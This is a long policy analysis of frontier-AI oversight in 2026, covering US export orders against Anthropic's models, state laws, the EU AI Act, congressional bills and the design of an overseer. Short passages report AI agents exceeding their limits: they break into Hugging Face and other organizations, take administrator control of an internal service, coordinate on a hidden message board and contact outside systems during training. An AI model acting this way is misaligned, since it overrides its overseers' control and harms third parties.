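Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick wrote again to say that certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos without a license. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number of institutions at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. The second letter did not restore access to Fable, the version with safeguards, so for a few days the government allowed the more dangerous model to return while the public one stayed unavailable. That makes sense if officials worried mainly about who the users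 were.

Commerce lifted all the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how to release current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos, according to the June 30 letter (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The deal left Anthropic with continuing duties to the government that no statute imposes on it, and that no other developer has to accept unless it makes a similar deal.

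On June 26, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had requested the limited release. No one had to invoke export law, although the letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier presumably made the request harder to refuse.

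The episode shows that the federal government can get a frontier model off the market within hours, but the law it used fits that purpose badly. Export controls restrict foreigners, so an American criminal remained legally free to use Fable, and Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check every user's nationality. Other developers may have that ability. Anthropic didn't deny that the government needs a power to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to create one, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

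### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by August 1, as Executive Order 14409 required. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

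The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. The framework also reportedly limits what a company's own employees can do with a new model during the 30-day review. These leaked details are second-hand and could be wrong or out of date. If they are right, the government has put some limits on internal use, which most proposals neglect, but has exempted open-source releases, the only kind a developer can't reverse.

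Some secrecy is justified. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass those particular tests, and it could show attackers which abilities worry the government. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts this and agrees that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects to hiding the level of ability that triggers a review. She points out that export rules have for decades specified which strength of encryption or speed of computer required a license, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could do the same for AI by publishing the threshold.

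De Mooy also writes that before the framework existed, the government pressured developers, who probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. "Voluntary" is therefore a poor description of the system, but "license" isn't quite right either. A company refused a license normally receives a decision it can challenge, while one that gives in to an informal request has no decision to appeal, and the public doesn't learn what the government asked for.

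### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

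- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes them if they don't
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the team and the auditor

The accord improves on Executive Order 14409 by including biological and chemical threats and by applying during training. If the promised controls had been in place and working in July, they might have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing". The companies choose their own auditors, who report to the companies' boards, and the accord says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

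On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, among its leaders. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee review its compliance. An auditor hired at the end of December would have about a month to judge the controls before that review, while the company was still setting the standards for them.

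A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty under the accord. The FTC might be able to act if a company falsely told the public it had an independent auditor, since a false statement that misleads consumers about something important to them counts as deception. Enforcement would depend on the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

The companies have also promised to meet regularly to set standards, but competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Defense Production Act offers a remedy, as LawAI noted in 2024. If the President approves a voluntary agreement under section 708, companies that follow it have a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI thought such agreements could support a kind of voluntary licensing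 and even cover a pause in large training runs.

### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and manage the dangers of using their models internally. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. No official has to approve the framework or the release.

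The law also gives the state some information that the public doesn't get. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably do more harm than the penalty.

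SB 53, as signed, defines an incident narrowly. The theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the breach met that condition is arguable. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would not require death or injury for the theft of weights to count.

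New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The main differences concern enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. That office could provide something closer to real oversight than California's arrangement, in which one agency receives the reports and the attorney general brings the lawsuits.

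Neither law, as first signed, requires an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 does. California's new legislation from autumn 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, creates a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Such a process can establish which auditors are competent and independent enough, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. Demand for auditors may come from the Illinois law and from the White House accord, whose signatories all need an auditor by the end of December.

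### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also apply the rules to a model that used less. A developer can argue that a model this presumption applies to doesn't present such risks, but it has to follow the rules unless the Commission agrees.

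The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the notice can be due before training starts. This is the closest current law comes to the pre-training notice that the four US senators proposed in 2024.

Developers of these models must then test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signatories send the Commission a report on each model's safety by the time they release it. They also agree to deadlines for a first report on an incident, which range from two days when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure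 to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, is five days, even if nobody is hurt.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model for the evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the developer reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3%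 of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers come from a law written for the purpose, so their legal basis is clearer than that of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The Commission can also discuss its concerns with a developer first and make the company's promises legally binding. This resembles how the American dispute ended, but it follows a written procedure.

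EU oversight is weakest during development. The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and it largely excludes research and testing before then. It can cover the earlier development of a model that a company later sells. But OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face breach, so the Commission would have struggled to show that its rules applied.

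### Who has duties toward whom at each stage

The California, New York and EU laws impose duties on developers but not on compute providers. The EU requires a developer to protect the physical infrastructure behind its model, so a developer that rents chips has to secure that protection through its contract with the cloud company. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The binding duties on hardware suppliers therefore come mainly from US export rules for chips, which focus on foreign customers. When an American company rents enough computing for a frontier model, no one else has to tell a government, so governments depend on the developer to report the run.

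| Stage | US federal government | States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Export licenses for chips, with checks on some foreign customers | No duties on compute providers in California or New York | No duties on compute providers |
| **Development and internal use** | Power to demand information, if the Defense Production Act is still in force; voluntary controls under the accord | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois; regular reports on internal use in California | Notice at 10^25 operations; testing and security for models meant for the market |
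| **Release** | Voluntary access for up to 30 days; license orders under export law, on disputed authority | Transparency reports, with no approval needed | Safety duties; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| **Penalties** | Criminal and civil under export law; none under the accord | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

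## How do the 2026 bills in the US Congress divide the work?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's models off the market because Congress had never passed a law for removing them. Several later bills would create such a law. They differ most over who checks a developer's safety work and who can stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most useful bill to study in detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive most of the reports.

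### More duties for bigger companies

The bill covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The company's other duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

| Developer | Size over 36 months | Duties added at this size |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Public report when it releases a model; incident reports |
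| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Registration; a published safety framework; a yearly audit; reports on internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe that one had occurred. The June discussion draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. If an incident put lives at imminent risk, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

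A large developer would have to register before it could develop, release or run a frontier model. To register, it would only have to pay a fee and file its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This differs from a license because no official would decide whether the company was fit to train a model. The filing would identify the company but not its training runs, so it would not replace the notice before training that the four senators proposed in 2024. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

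The release report must include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer can wait until the model's release to publish the report, which leaves outsiders no time to act on it beforehand. If the release is confidential for security reasons, the developer can send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later. This option would suit a release to a few vetted partners, like OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June.

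"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. The model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
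- by evading the control of its developer or user

The third item fills the gap that MIRI criticized in the senators' framework, but the words "single incident" leave another. A model that committed a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each would do $2 billion in damage, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

### Two kinds of outside check

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The verification organization would judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions were good enough. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but fail the assessment, although the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

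A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that caused $100 billion in damage. The expected loss would be $100 million, so a model expected to bring $1 billion in benefits would pass. It would still pass if that chance were nine times as high. The bill sets no upper limit on the risk, and the people who would bear it may not be the ones who benefit. Estimates of both the benefits and the risk would also be very uncertain, which gives a developer a lot of room to argue.

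An assessment would follow these steps:

1. The verification organization examines the company's unredacted records, its systems and its staff. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it has done or will do about any recommended corrections.
3. Within seven days of that, the organization gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
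4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion.

The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment, for example after an incident. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The procedure is weakest when the opinion in step 3 is negative and the danger isn't imminent. The FRONTIER Act has penalties for refusing access or failing to file a response, but it lists none for failing to make a recommended correction. The Under Secretary might be able to fix this through regulations, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". As the bill stands, a developer could report every six months that it disagreed with its assessor and continue without making the correction.

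The developer would also choose the organization that assesses it. Only a few companies are likely to be very large developers, so a strict organization could lose much of its income by losing one client. To counter this pressure, the bill would require organizations to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry, and they could lose their licenses if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed willful misconduct. More firms might enter the market as a result, but they would have one less reason to be careful.

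Trahan's November 19 revisions include corrective orders, which could deal with developers that ignore their assessors. They also include assigned evaluators, which would keep developers from choosing lenient ones.

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident, but the Under Secretary would have to review only the reports that come from developers. The bill has no channel for reporting other violations, such as a misleading safety framework, and does not protect employees from retaliation for reporting them. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes slightly too far in claiming that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, which has been in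 committee since May 2025.

### How Commerce could stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users and uses. The procedure would be:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
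2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, must share the evidence, and has the burden of showing that it supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the decision on the hearing if that comes first.
4. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, before the provisional order expires. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

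If a developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue the final order. A Secretary who missed the deadline could not serve the same provisional order again without materially different facts. This protects developers from an endless series of temporary orders, but a Commerce Department short of technical staff might run out of time and lose a justified order.

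Under this bill, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had followed, except on constitutional claims. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so they too could have ended before any judge considered the evidence, though Anthropic would at least have been able to see it at a hearing. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order and overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but would not make its own fresh assessment of how dangerous the model was.

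Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so a developer could not evade it through distillation. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted with them. It would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

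The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Anthropic received on June 12 would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk. But the government might give a different reason, such as keeping the model away from foreign intelligence services, and argue that export law still applied. The government gave no reason in the June letter, so a court would first have had to determine the reason.

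### Which state laws would survive

Since at least 2025, Congress has been arguing about whether to preempt state AI laws. In July of that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

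The draft that came before the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge state measures in court. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that the sponsors then narrowed the clause to cover only the catastrophic risks that the federal bill addresses, and that this change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

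The July bill has no three-year limit, but it covers only disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. They could still protect children, enforce consumer and privacy law, and regulate the organizations that use AI.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is aimed at, so the word "new" does not appear to spare laws that already exist. State attorneys general would keep a role, since they could request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

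The clause would leave two gaps. First, it would limit what states can require of anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, its developer would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and a state could not require the developer to report incidents or hire an auditor. The Under Secretary could not lower the federal threshold either. Second, the bill does not delay preemption, but it would give large developers up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. States might therefore have to stop enforcing their own laws before the federal replacements applied.

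Trahan's revisions would turn the clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Her office had not released the full text by the end of November, and the wording will matter because it can be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that failed this year after the White House opposed it. The bill would have required incident reports within 15 days, which is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but it would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. Courts might have trouble ranking these two laws as a whole. Comparing them one provision at a time would be easier, and would let Utah keep the right to sue while the federal deadline replaced its own.

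The technology industry argues that one national rule would be cheaper to follow. The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 of them in 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a few frontier safety laws would cost, especially since New York's closely resembles California's.

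A federal floor would give developers less certainty, because states could always add duties. But it would also limit the harm from mistakes in the federal law. If Congress set the compute threshold too high or defined incidents too narrowly, a state could fill the gap without waiting for Congress to amend the law. That seems a strong reason to prefer a floor while regulators are still learning which rules work.

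The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which a developer's AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

### A shutdown power that leaves out tests

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which has a narrower purpose, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

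According to Broadband Breakfast, a system is covered only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, $100 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same money would now pay for nearly 3 × 10^26, so the threshold measured in operations rises automatically as prices fall.

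The revenue condition causes a bigger problem because a new model has no revenue from the previous year. It could therefore escape coverage for months after its release, when people know least about it. Regulators could avoid this by treating all versions of a product such as ChatGPT as one system.

The bill also leaves out incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company doesn't offer to third parties. Between them, these two limits would probably have excluded most of the serious incidents disclosed in 2026:

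- The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers, but the exclusion for testing would still apply.
- Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests.
- GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing them.
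- The agent that contacted an outside chatbot on September 20 was in a training run, which may not count as testing. But it ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not offer to anyone else.

A regulator could argue that an attack on another company's computers takes place outside the test, even if it began inside it. This argument might bring the incidents involving released models back into scope, but it would not do so for the September training run.

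The exclusion is sensible insofar as developers deliberately have their models attack simulated networks, and the department doesn't need a report each time an attack succeeds. Excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment would avoid those reports while still requiring developers to report attacks on real organizations.

The FRONTIER Act handles testing better. It counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, even during a test. Its only exception for testing covers models that deceive their developers in evaluations designed to bring out that behavior. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. If agents taking administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal services counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI might have argued that it had repaired the service and still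 controlled the model. The Under Secretary's regulations would need to settle such cases in advance.

### Review before release, or a ban

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would let a developer release a model without waiting for the government. Among the proposals that would make developers wait, Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Opponents blocked Warner's bill on September 29.

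The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict development much more. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23 (S. 5493), and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day (H.R. 10538). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

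The bill would then ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

The pause would apply to many more people than the leading developers. Some open-weight models already took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a hospital that fine-tuned one on its own records would break the law. The length of the pause would depend on staffing. A Congress that refused to fund the department, or a president who left its posts empty, could make a temporary pause last for years. That may be an advantage for supporters who want development to stop, but a government that wanted the pause to end could fill the posts and write weak rules.

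### What Anthropic would accept

Anthropic and OpenAI have each drafted legislation. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. The draft would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review each developer and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

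Under the policy framework behind the draft, the rules would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. They would therefore cover a company that spent $2 billion a year on AI research but had no revenue yet, which the FRONTIER Act would exclude because it requires both revenue and spending.

Anthropic's draft would make it harder to stop a model. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt it, and no other agency could suspend it. The danger would have to be near and foreseeable, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a judge apparently could not halt a model for helping someone make a nerve agent.

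Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since a single official shut down two of its models by letter in June. The design would also benefit the public, because an official could not use the power to punish a company for political reasons without convincing a judge. But the government would lose time while a dangerous model was running. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but a judge with no technical staff would have to rely on whatever Commerce and the developer presented. The FRONTIER Act gives the government the benefit of the doubt for up to 45 days, whereas Anthropic's draft gives it to the developer until a judge rules.

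### Who would watch the hardware?

The FRONTIER Act has no duties specific to compute providers and mentions computing power only to define which models and developers it covers. The published descriptions of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and Anthropic's draft don't mention any duties for compute providers either.

| Proposal | Hardware | Development and internal use | Release | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
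|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | None | Safety framework, reports on internal use, incident reports | Public report, no waiting period | Auditors; licensed verification organizations for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, with later court review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None reported | Unreleased systems not covered | Ability to shut down; incident reports | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
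| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None reported | No training or fine-tuning above 10^25 operations during the pause | No new releases during the pause | New Department of AI | The act itself, which the new department would enforce |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Testing, safety plans, incident reports | Public report | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
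| Chip-control bills | Location checks; limits on sales and remote access | None | None | Commerce | Nobody; the bills restrict chips |

These proposals leave hardware to the chip-control bills, which mainly concern China, and cloud providers would still have no duty to report an American customer's training run. Without such reports, the Under Secretary would have no independent record showing that a company had become a frontier developer, which is a practical weakness in the FRONTIER Act. A pause on training would depend even more on these records, because enforcers would have to find runs that someone was trying to hide.

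The FRONTIER Act could still affect compute providers in an emergency. An order binds anyone who knows about it and takes part with the developer in the forbidden activity, so if Commerce sent a copy to the cloud company running the model, the company would probably have to stop or face the same penalties. The bill's preemption clause concerns obligations on AI developers, so it would probably leave states free to require cloud companies to run customer checks, as California tried to do in 2024.

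### What happens when this Congress ends

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted a vote before the end of the session. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was in committee in both chambers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which is separate from Warner's proposal of the same name. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were in talks, and Maria Cantwell had her own framework. The American AI Security Act was another competing proposal.

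The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which helps supporters of a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going beyond federal standards. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set a floor for state laws. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto by President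 Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on which main ideas to put into a final bill or whether it should preempt state laws. The proposals include safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a kill switch. Audits and incident reports seem the most likely basis for a compromise, because both the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft include them. Preemption will be harder to settle, because Trahan's revisions would give up the single national standard that attracted Republicans to the July bill.

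## Who should the overseer be, and what would it need?

The 2026 bills would give oversight to an office in the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security or a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The senators' 2024 framework left the choice to Congress and suggested an interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. To compare these options, we need to know what the work would require.

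### What each stage requires

Oversight at the hardware stage mostly involves checking records. The overseer needs electricity data, reports on chip sales and clusters, analysts who can trace the owners of shell companies, and agents who can visit data centers. Export investigators and bank regulators already do similar work, though they would need engineers to tell them whether two sites were training the same model.

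During development, the overseer needs people inside the companies. Its security inspectors must be able to attack a network themselves, read the logs and question staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. An AI overseer that put two inspectors in each of five companies would need only ten inspectors, plus specialists to join them after an incident. But the inspectors would have to understand research by people who earn far more than federal employees.

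At release, the overseer needs testers and computing power. Running a model is fairly cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulated attacks, using 100 million tokens each, would cost $10,000. The overseer also needs its own chips, because it has to try removing the safeguards from models meant for open-weight release and run some tests on classified networks.

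Some tests also require secret knowledge. Biologists can judge many answers about pathogens from published research, but only someone who knows how nuclear weapons work can tell whether a model has worked out a real design. US law calls such information "restricted data", and Smith points out that the Energy Department has jurisdiction over it. Testers need security clearances to see it, and getting one can take months.

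Smith thinks an overseer's speed may matter more than anything else, because it has to react to unexpected advances. It could begin with contractors, but he expects it would eventually need its own experts in machine learning, cybersecurity and computer engineering.

### Passing information between the stages

The overseer also has to combine what it learns at each stage. Suppose a cloud company reports a cluster of 60,000 H100 chips, with a peak of about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, and names the developer renting it. The developer then gives notice of a 60-day training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on this cluster. At 40% of its peak speed, the cluster would need about 145 days. An official who saw only the training notice would miss this discrepancy, which may mean that the developer is using other chips as well or has misstated the size or length of the run.

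The release review should draw on what happened during training. If the developer's monitors caught the model searching for hidden files, the testers should look for the same behavior in the finished version. The testers also need to know they have received the right model, so for each saved version the developer could record a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight) and which earlier version it came from.

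Some information from the later stages has to get back to those responsible for the hardware. If release tests show that a model is unusually good at hacking, it becomes more valuable to thieves, and the inspectors may have to demand better protection for the data center that stores it. If the overseer orders a developer to stop, the developer's cloud providers also need to know.

This can fail even within one company. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July 5 break-in didn't know about the agents' message board, which another team had seen in May. Three agencies that each oversaw one stage could easily make the same mistake. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would limit access to reports on incidents and internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". This is a sensible precaution, but the office would have to decide in advance who needs to know what. The bill also doesn't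 require cluster reports, so the office could not make the comparison in the example above.

A complete file would be very attractive to foreign spies, since it would show where each model's weights were and which safeguards had failed. The overseer could reduce this risk by keeping the details in separate systems and giving each cluster, training run and model an ID number that all its staff could use.

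### How CFIUS decides

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and eight other departments and offices have a vote, including Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. Its procedure has four steps:

1. The companies file a notice. This is voluntary for most deals, but the committee can also start a review itself, even after a deal has closed.
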